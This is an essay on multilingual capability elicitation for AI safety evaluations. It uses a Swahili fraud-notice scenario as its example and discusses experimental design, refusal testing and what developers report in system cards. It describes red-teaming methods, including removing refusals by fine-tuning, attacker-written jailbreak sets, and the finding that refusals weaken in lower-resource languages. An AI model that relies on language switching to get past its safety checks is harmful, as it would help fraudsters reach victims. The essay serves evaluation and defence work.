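An evaluator who wants to know what a fraudster could get from the model has to choose a language for each of the instructions, the documents, the reasoning and the notice. According to *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), the best combination depends on the task, the language, the quality of the translation, how the model splits text into tokens, and the model itself. The evaluator therefore has to find it by experiment. The evaluator compares combinations on some of the test items, picks the best one for each kind of task, such as recalling local facts or writing a notice, and then scores it once on items not used to choose it.

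### Choosing the languages

AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to estimate what a model could do for different malicious actors, who vary in technical skill, expertise and computing resources. An evaluator can treat command of a language as another resource. A test for the fraudster who lives in the town should include Swahili prompts and let the tester reject drafts. A test for one who works from abroad and knows only English should use English prompts and give the model no feedback.

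The victims read Swahili, so the final notice must be in Swahili. The response language is still open, because the model could write the notice directly or draft it in English and then translate it. If the model can search the web, the language of the useful pages also matters.

An evaluator who starts from the threat will not test only in a language that nobody in the scenario would use, but may still overlook a relevant one, such as a regional language that the townspeople speak at home.

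### Crossing the languages

An evaluator can run the same items with the prompt, the reasoning and the response each in English or Swahili, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 set-ups. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, published a detailed plan for an experiment of this kind before they had any results. They intend to use 240 items in English and seven other languages. For each of the seven, the item and the reasoning will both be in that language, or only one of them will be, with the other in English. A shared all-English baseline brings the total to 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 conditions. To isolate the response language, they plan to stop the model after it has reasoned, copy its internal state, and have each copy answer in a different language.

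Models often don't reason in the language they are told to use, which can bias a comparison of reasoning languages. If a model reasons in Swahili as instructed only on easy questions, counting only those runs would make reasoning in Swahili look better than it is. Zhu and Wang will therefore group every run by its assigned language, whether or not the model used it, as medical researchers do in an intention-to-treat analysis. They will report language mixing separately.

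*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) supports treating a model's use of the requested language and its accuracy as separate outcomes. When the researchers gave small Qwen models maths problems in English and told them to reason in various languages, accuracy hardly changed with the language requested, so failing to switch languages did not mean failing to solve the problem. Forcing the switch can reduce accuracy, as it did with Yoruba in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

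### AISI's protocol with language as the variable

The AISI protocol is a checklist for any elicitation experiment. It covers choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, running a pilot study, protecting against data leakage, and fixing egregious failures. Each item has a particular meaning when the experiment varies the language.

The baseline would normally be the English prompt that the evaluator would otherwise have used. But if the evaluator spends three days improving that prompt and then machine-translates it into Swahili, a poor Swahili score may be due to the unrevised translation rather than the language. The prompt in each language should get about the same amount of revision, ideally from someone who speaks that language.

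An evaluator who wants to find out how much language matters should hold everything else fixed, but one who wants to find out how high the score can go should let each language have its own wording, examples and token limit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes a similar distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under its approach, scoring should always be the same across conditions, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to learn what a model is capable of.

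In the pilot, the evaluator reads a few complete transcripts in each language, looking for replies in the wrong language, answers cut off by the token limit, and tool calls that fail because of a single Swahili word. METR would count most of these as spurious failures, which the evaluator should fix before comparing results.

In elicitation, data leakage means that information from the final test items has influenced the choice of set-up. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Translated items can easily leak. If the English version of a question is in the tuning set and the Swahili version is in the final set, the evaluator has already tuned on that question. Evaluators should divide the questions before translating them, so that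 all versions of a question stay in the same set.

Those percentages would leave too few items for most tests against a danger threshold. If a benchmark has 200 items, using 25% for the final score leaves only 50, and a result of 70% then has a margin of error of about 13 points. The Network says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. An evaluator with few items can split them in half, choose a set-up on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two results.

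### The cost, and how to run fewer set-ups

Each part of the test that can be in either language doubles the number of set-ups. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) divided a prompt into four parts, which were the instructions, the material to work on, the worked examples and the output. Having each part in either of two languages gives 16 set-ups, and leaving out the examples adds another eight. They ran 24 for most combinations of language and task, on models such as GPT-3.5 that are now several generations old.

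Set-ups that mixed English with the test language usually did best. On a Swahili test of logical inference, the best mixed set-up scored 73%, compared with about 57% when everything was in English and 46% when everything was in Swahili. In question answering, leaving the source text in its original language helped in every language tested.

Sixteen set-ups on 100 tuning items produce 1,600 answers for each language and kind of task, which is a lot if people have to grade them. Engineers have long used fractional factorial designs to reduce the number of runs in such experiments, and a worked example in NIST's statistics handbook tests four factors in eight runs. A simple way to choose eight set-ups here is to run only those in which an even number of the four parts is in Swahili, which gives one with none, six with two and one with all four. Each part is in Swahili in four set-ups and in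 English in the other four, so the evaluator can still estimate the average effect of changing its language.

Testing only these eight set-ups leaves some joint effects ambiguous. Suppose the model does better when the instructions and the source text are in the same language. In these set-ups, whenever those two parts match, the examples and the output also match each other, so the evaluator can't tell which match helped. Statisticians call this a resolution IV design. By the definition in MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs*, the effect of a single part can't be confused with the joint effect of two parts, but one joint effect can be confused with another. MathWorks also shows a design that tests seven factors in eight of 128 possible runs, but it confuses single effects with joint ones. It would be a poor choice here because matching languages could easily matter as much as any one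 language does.

Researchers who tune prompts test an even smaller fraction of the possible combinations. *TCARD* (2026) describes an experiment that used 15 optional prompt components, three at a time, and ran 21 of the 455 possible prompts on the same 200 maths problems. Testing so few combinations is good for finding promising components, but it may miss the best combination. An evaluator who tests only a fraction of the set-ups should then run the combination that the results suggest is best, along with one or two close rivals.

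The tuning set can be fairly small if the set-ups differ a lot in success rate. If their true success rates are 60% and 50%, testing each on its own 30 items would pick the worse one about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for 100 items each. When two set-ups are nearly equal, picking the worse one is more likely but lowers the success rate only slightly.

### Why the winner needs a fresh score

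Mondshine and colleagues reported the best set-up for each language on the same 250 items they had used to compare the set-ups, so their top scores are probably somewhat too high. If an evaluator tried 24 set-ups, each with a true success rate of 50%, and gave each one a separate set of 250 items, luck alone would lift the best score to about 56% on average. The inflation in their results would be less than 6 points, because all the set-ups got the same items and so shared much of the luck. It can't account for the whole 16-point lead over English on the Swahili test.

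Scoring the best set-up on held-out items removes the bias that comes from choosing it by its score on the tuning items. It doesn't correct the grader's errors or any loss from trying too few set-ups. METR treats a tuning score far above the held-out score as a sign that the evaluator has overfitted the set-up to the tuning items, and suggests trying a less closely fitted version to see whether the overfitting has lowered the final score.

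### Letting the model pick the language

The evaluator may not know in which language a model can recall a fact. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had models look for the answer in languages other than the question's. Their main test was ECLeKTic, a set of questions about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the 12 languages covered. The researchers asked about each subject in the other languages.

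In their most successful method, the model first reasons about which language the information is most likely to be in, then translates the question into that language, answers it, and translates the answer back. For example, one question asked in Italian where an Argentine lawyer had studied. When it worked through English, the model named the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible but wrong answer. When it could choose the language, it noted that the lawyer's name was Hispanic, switched to Spanish, and correctly named the National University of La Plata.

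The model can also do this 13 times and combine the answers, either by majority vote or by a method that can select an answer found in only a few languages. The table shows the results on ECLeKTic. The last column counts a question as correct if any of the 13 attempts got it right.

| Method | Final answer correct (%) | Any attempt correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly in the language of the question | 38.4 | – |
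| Reason first, in the language of the question | 44.6 | – |
| Go through English | 47.6 | – |
| Go through the article's language, which the prompt names | 51.0 | – |
| Let the model choose the language | 53.1 | – |
| 13 attempts in the language of the question | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| 13 attempts, with the model choosing each time | 59.3 | 81.7 |

Letting the model choose the language raised the score by 14.7 points, but written reasoning without any change of language accounts for 6.2 of those. With 13 attempts each, the methods scored 50.6% without a change of language and 59.3% with one. Changing the language therefore adds about 9 points on these questions, whether the model gets one attempt or thirteen.

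Working through several languages within a single response added nothing. Diskind and colleagues found that the model stuck with its first answer in 99% of such responses. An evaluator who wants independent attempts should run them in separate conversations.

ECLeKTic is a favourable test of letting the model choose the language, because it tests facts that are mostly written up in one language. But the method also raised accuracy on more widely documented facts, from 55% to about 70%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking so that they could see its output. A newer model that thinks at length may already consider which language to search its memory in, and would then gain less from this method.

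The method reduces the language shortfall when nobody knows the best language in advance. It can't recover facts that the model never learned, and nobody has shown that it helps with tasks like writing a notice. It also depends on combining the answers well, judging by the gap between 59.3% and 81.7%.

### Why "right in any language" is not a score

It is tempting to report the last column, on the grounds that the model evidently knew the answer. But if a model makes k independent guesses at a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is

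1 − (3/4)ᵏ

If a four-option question counts as correct when the model answers it correctly in any language, a model that guesses independently in each language would score 44% on average with two languages and about 98% with thirteen. Real guesses aren't independent, because a model tends to favour the same wrong option in several languages, so the inflation is usually smaller. It can still be large enough to hide any effect of language.

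Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, report that asking in 17 languages and counting any correct answer raised scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, from about 45% to about 90%. Under the same scoring rule, 17 independent guesses would score 99% and four would score 68%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 65.9% when it answered four times in English and 70.0% when it answered in four different languages, so varying the language added about 4 points to repetition alone. This advantage disappeared when the researchers took a majority vote, as a user without the answer key might. Repeated English then scored 53.6% and the four languages scored 51.7%.

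The same problem affects the extra 4.4% of region-dependent questions in INCLUDE-2.0 that GPT-5.5 got right only in English. If it had guessed in English on the 23.2% that it missed in the original language, it would have gained 5.8 points, so the extra 4.4 points could be luck.

Voting across languages can even make a judge less accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) tested how well a small judge model could mark answers to causal reasoning questions as right or wrong, when half of the answers were right. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 49.0%, about chance, when it judged translations of each item and took a vote. When the researchers instead showed the judge its conflicting verdicts and reasons and had it reconsider, its accuracy rose to 63.4%. The same method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.4%.

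An evaluator can count a model as successful if any of its answers is correct, provided the user could tell which one is right, as the fraudster who lives in the town can with drafts of the notice. The evaluator should then allow only as many attempts as that user would make. Giving the model the same number of attempts in one language shows how much of the gain comes from repetition rather than from using several languages.

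### Finding out why a score is low

Even with the best set-up, a model may score poorly in Swahili, and the evaluator needs to know whether it lacks the skill, misread the request or refused to help.

The grammar test in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* is a quick way to screen a model for weak command of a language. It uses 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other has a single wrong ending. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability, so it doesn't have to write anything and nobody has to grade answers. The researchers also placed a short cue before the sentences, saying in English or in the language itself that a sentence in that language would follow.

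Averaged over the largest model in each of six families, the released versions scored 78.3% without a cue, 80.1% with the English cue and 80.6% with the native one. Naming the language in English produced most of the gain, and Gemma 4 scored higher with the English cue than with the native one. An evaluator who compared the native cue only with no cue would attribute to Swahili an improvement that the English cue also produces. The difference between the scores with the two cues is a better screen, and a large difference would be a reason to test that language first.

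A small difference is weak evidence. The study tested only agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, so the result doesn't indicate whether the model knows the local ward office. Some lower-resource languages had few sentence pairs, so their individual scores are uncertain. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders can always get for open-weight models but often can't get for commercial ones.

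**Comprehension checks** show whether the model understood the request. The evaluator can ask the model, in a separate conversation, to state in English what the user wants, as Nawal and colleagues did. This keeps the evaluator from recording a misreading as a refusal or a lack of skill. The check doesn't detect a model that understands Swahili but can't write it. The evaluator should keep the misunderstood items in the overall score and report the check alongside it, because dropping them would leave a set of unusually easy requests.

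**Harmless control tasks** help to separate refusal from weak skill. For the notice, the control could be a genuine announcement of the same length and format about a vaccination day. Take an invented result:

| Language | Harmless notices that are convincing | Fraudulent notices that are convincing | Fraudulent as a share of harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 30% | 38% |
| Swahili | 40% | 25% | 63% |

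Judged only on the fraudulent notices, the model looks slightly safer in Swahili. The controls show that in Swahili it writes half as many good notices of any kind and holds back much less when the notice is fraudulent. The last column will be wrong if the two kinds of notice differ in difficulty, so someone who knows the town should compare their difficulty before the test. METR's guidelines suggest another use for controls, since a low success rate on easy tasks may point to a problem with the elicitation.

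### Native writers and fine-tuning

Native speakers can write prompts the way a local user would, which avoids mistranslations and stilted phrasing. For ordinary school and exam content, they may add little. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compared human and machine translations of its questions in 43 languages and found that two models did no worse on the machine versions. Gao and colleagues got similar results from human and machine translations of GPQA. But high scores on a machine translation don't show that it reads naturally. Native writers probably help more with requests about a particular town, written in the informal Swahili that people type.

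The evaluator has to tell writers how much the user in the threat scenario knows, so that they don't supply details the user wouldn't know. Writers will also phrase the same request differently, so the evaluator should use several writers and report how much the results vary between them.

Fine-tuning can bring out more ability than any prompt. METR's guidelines call for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools, and an evaluator could do some of it in Swahili. There is some reason to expect hidden ability there. In the grammar study, the training that turns a raw model into a released one lowered average accuracy from 81.9% to 78.3%, with larger losses in lower-resource languages. Gemma 4 lost 14.5% of the items and gained only 2.9%, and its grasp of the lost items had tended to be weak already. Further training in the language might restore some of that ability,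 although this wasn't tested in the study.

To learn whether Swahili training adds anything, the evaluator could fine-tune two copies of the model on the same worked examples, one with answers in English and the other with answers in Swahili. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) similarly keeps the content of the examples fixed while changing the language of the responses. If the examples are harmless and cover other subjects, the copies will learn less about forging notices.

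Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and help it better understand instructions in Swahili. Because fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, it is best to report the scores from before and after separately.

### What the report should state

The Network advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, why they discarded any, and how they combined repeated attempts, and to keep the full logs. AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. A failed experiment with language is also useful evidence that the evaluator looked for a gap. The table gives an invented entry for each item in a report on the notice.

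| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Threat and languages | A resident who writes Swahili and some English; victims who read Swahili; no regional language tested |
| Model and settings | Version, provider, reasoning effort, token limit, and whether safeguards were on |
| Language of each part | Instructions, documents and notice in Swahili; reasoning in English |
| Reasoning language observed | English in 94% of runs, mixed in the rest |
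| Prompt writers | Three Swahili speakers from the region, given only what a resident would know |
| Set-ups tried | Eight of 16 on 100 tuning items, with all the scores in an appendix |
| Score on tuning items | 58% |
| Score on 300 held-out items | 52% (95% interval 46–58%) |
| English baseline, same held-out items | 31% (26–36%) |
| Attempts and counting rule | One attempt per item |
| Reasons for failure | 6% refused, 11% misread the request, 31% had poor wording or wrong details |
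| Harmless control notices | 58% convincing |
| Graders | Two local readers, with the rate at which they agreed |
| Elicitation not tried | Fine-tuning and web search |

METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

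## Which languages developers and governments test in

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards that comes out with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable is the public version of the same model, with extra safeguards. Anthropic names the languages it used in its simplest refusal tests and in two knowledge tests, but not those it used in its tests for dangerous chemical, biological or cyber abilities.

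### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The table covers the main tests in Anthropic's card and the refusal tests in a card that OpenAI published two days later.

| Developer and test | What it measures | Languages stated | How the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single harmful and harmless requests | Refusal | Seven | One rate for all seven together |
| Anthropic, longer conversations with a simulated user | Refusal | None | One rate per topic |
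| Anthropic, Global-MMLU | General knowledge | 42 | One average |
| Anthropic, MILU | General and Indian cultural knowledge | 11 | One average |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological tests | Dangerous capability | None | Scores and expert ratings |
| Anthropic, cyber tests | Dangerous capability | None | Scores |
| OpenAI, challenging requests and jailbreaks | Refusal | None | Rates per category |

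Anthropic sent its single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the answers to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The model refused none of the harmless requests. But a single rate for all seven languages doesn't show whether they differ. If each language had the same number of requests, a harmful-response rate of 5.3% could mean 5.3% in every language, or 2% in six and 25% in the seventh.

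Anthropic counts an answer as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm, so even a garbled answer would count. This probably matters little here, because Choi and colleagues found that large models rarely fail in well-resourced languages. The choice of languages is a bigger limitation, because none of the seven languages tested is as poorly resourced as Swahili or Yoruba, where refusal often weakens most.

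The knowledge tests cover many more languages. The model averaged 94.0% on Global-MMLU, whose 42 languages include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic gives no separate English score for either test, so readers can't calculate the gap between English and the other languages. A language scoring 25 points below all the others would lower the 42-language average by only 0.6 points. Still, the high average suggests that the model understands many languages in which Anthropic reports no refusal test. If it seldom refuses harmful requests in those languages, its answers could cause real harm instead of failing because of poor language ability.

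Anthropic put a lot of work into other kinds of elicitation for its dangerous-capability tests. It used a version of the model without refusal training for the human-run biology tests and some automated ones, because refusals had been lowering the scores. The experts in the human-run tests could generally use extended thinking, web search and research tools. On ExploitBench, which divides progress towards a working software exploit into 16 steps, Anthropic also ran the model with software that prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. That raised the average from 11.8 steps to 12.6. Anthropic reports no similar comparison between prompt languages.

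Language would probably make little difference to some of these tests. In one biology test, the model receives a table of RNA sequences with measurements and has to predict the values for other sequences, so only the instructions could be in another language. In a test on the Firefox browser, the model produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, so prompting in another language could hardly raise its score.

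An English-only test can make a verdict falsely safe only if the verdict puts the model below the threshold. Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so that verdict can't be falsely safe. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of a higher threshold, replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Its reasons included the model's poor strategic judgement and weak original ideas, and the ideas stayed weak despite better prompting. Changing the language seems unlikely to fix either weakness, but Anthropic doesn't state whether any of the expert testers tried it.

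OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not give the languages of its tests on challenging requests and jailbreaks. The challenging requests may well include several languages, because OpenAI built that set to represent difficult conversations with real users. Attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts. To check that the model's resistance was general, OpenAI took half of these prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It could check in the same way whether resistance carries over to languages absent from the safety training.

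### What the developers' own forum recommends

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, dated 7 July 2026, is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief warns that English-only assessments "may understate what a model can surface" when the relevant knowledge exists mainly in other languages. It gives no measurement of such a gap for weapons or hacking. It bases the warning on the fact that technical literature and expert communities exist in many languages, which is weaker evidence than the results on local exam questions.

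Since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests tiers of coverage:

- High-priority languages would get full capability tests. Evaluators would choose them by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
- Additional languages would get basic capability tests.
- Lower-resource languages would get a minimum safety floor and targeted research.

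Jailbreak tests would cover more languages than capability tests, because an attacker can use any language, even one that few ordinary users write in.

This division fits much of the evidence, since prompting in the local language tends to help most in higher-resource languages, while refusals tend to weaken most in lower-resource ones. However, the brief lists no languages for any tier. If Swahili fell into the lowest one, an evaluator might test whether the model refuses to write the forged notice but not how well it could write one. The tiers would also need regular revision, because next year's models may write well in languages that today's models handle badly.

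The Forum also recommends reporting results by language, type of harm, elicitation method and disagreement between graders, instead of as a single score. Anthropic's card, published eight weeks later, doesn't do this for language. The Forum also advises testing the model and the finished product separately. Developers often add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the Forum says it is unclear whether safety weakens outside English because of the model, the classifiers or both. Anthropic ran its seven-language test without the real-time screening it uses in production. That isolates the model, but doesn't measure how well the screening works in Hindi or Korean.

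### Baselines in the user's own language

For weapons and hacking, the Forum wants evaluators to measure uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than with other resources alone. It calls for baselines built from web searches and reference material in the target language.

A baseline measured in the target language can change the result even when the model does worse in that language. The table shows an invented example, where each score is how much of a technical task a person completes.

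| Person | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in English | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Works in Swahili, searches only in Swahili | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Works in Swahili, also uses free translation software | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

The model helps a Swahili speaker without translation software more than twice as much as it helps an English speaker, but it helps a Swahili speaker who has the software less than it helps the English speaker. An evaluator who looked only at scores would think English the cautious choice in both cases, because the language gap is −15 points. Evaluators therefore can't predict the direction of the error without measuring the baseline.

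An essay in TIME made the same basic argument in 2024. Studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation had found that AI systems were no better than search engines at giving people information for biological weapons. The essay objected that this research included almost no testing outside English, although Western efforts against armed groups concentrated on regions where few people speak English as a first language. It argued that a model could help people who work in Pashto, Arabic or Russian more than it helps English speakers, because they have worse alternatives, such as search engines that return little in their language or slow translation back and forth. It did not claim that models gave more dangerous answers in those languages.

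The essay's assumption that a model answers about as well in any language as in English was too strong for 2024 and is still wrong for many lower-resource languages. But the argument only requires the model's advantage over the alternatives to be larger in the user's language than in English. The studies criticised in the essay are also out of date, because the dispute has moved from whether models help at all to how much they help. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, seven of nine participants in a 16-hour exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease said they could not have completed the task without the model. A difference in baselines matters more when the help is substantial.

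### Commitments, codes and a benchmark

Public commitments to test in more languages are worded in general terms. In February 2026, signatories to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments recognised the need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A developer could satisfy this wording by testing whether its model gives good farming advice in Swahili, without testing for any dangerous ability.

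The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about elicitation, but its examples of elicitation measures don't mention language, so a developer could argue that thorough elicitation in English is enough.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, assesses how models respond across 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The benchmark tests safe behaviour, so a good result in Tamil would not show what a model could do in Tamil if someone removed its refusals. The Forum notes that multilingual safety benchmarks generally focus on harms such as hate speech and child safety, and include little on weapons or advanced hacking.

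### The case for testing in English first

Expert time is a large part of the cost. Testing in each new language requires people who know both the language and the field, since, as the Forum points out, native fluency alone is not enough to judge a chemistry or hacking task. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise used five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models. Repeating it in the seven languages of the refusal tests would take 35 biologists, 30 of them able to do expert work in a language other than English.

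The need for secrecy also makes it harder to test in more languages. A test item about weapons can contain dangerous information, and it could leak from every additional translator, translation service or grading platform that handles it. US export controls may also limit which foreign experts can see the material. Leaks also spoil the test. Anthropic is confident that its RNA test measures real skill partly because the sequences are unpublished.

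Third, language may matter little for knowledge that is the same everywhere. The commercial models showed fairly small gaps on the region-agnostic questions in INCLUDE-2.0, and biology and computer code are more like those questions than like questions about local customs.

English-first testing is easiest to defend for tasks such as writing exploits, where the code is the same in every country, and much harder to defend for fraud, impersonation and propaganda, which depend on local details and natural-sounding writing. Testing for those harms also involves fewer secrets, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave out languages such as Swahili. A reviewer who grades a forged notice about a local charge, for example, learns little that is dangerous.

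A developer that keeps its weapons evaluations secret can still estimate the language gap with harmless questions in the same field. Global-MMLU includes questions on biology, virology and computer security, and Anthropic has already run it in 42 languages. Anthropic could publish the scores by language and subject without running a new test or revealing secrets. Exam scores would not settle how large the gap is for weapons, but a large gap would indicate which language to use for a more expensive test.

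### Who runs the tests

The Forum sees government AI safety institutes as natural partners for tests in local languages, because they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how such partnerships divide the work. It covers 12 evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 on African languages, institutions or users, and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises.

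Adan and colleagues distinguished design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, funding, data and access to the models. In four of the projects, outsiders held most or all of both. In five, Africans led the design but either depended on outside infrastructure or ran no models. Three projects combined African-led design with at least partial control of the infrastructure, and two of those were rated highly independent. No project with design authority alone was rated more than partially independent.

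That last result is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also small and includes only projects with enough public documentation.

Kenya's institute graded Swahili answers in one joint exercise and wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the next, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the joint exercises. Four institutes that were not leading the later exercise contributed substantially to its design, and Kenya's was the only one of the four that did not run models. Canada has no documented model runs either, so national income alone doesn't explain the difference. The records don't show whether either country wanted a different role.

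This division of labour seriously hampers elicitation. If a Kenyan reviewer saw an agent fail because it had entered *kata* where the software expected "ward", they could report the problem but could not fix the prompt and try again. The people able to rerun the test would often be the least likely to notice that a Swahili prompt was stilted. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise.

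Computing power need not be the main obstacle, since one Ugandan speech-recognition project used about 20 hours of GPU time for its main study. Sustained testing is harder, because developers release new models every few months and all 12 projects relied on grants, free credits or other temporary support. None of the projects documents access to a model before its release, so even a well-designed Swahili test would have produced results after the developer had decided the model was safe enough to release.
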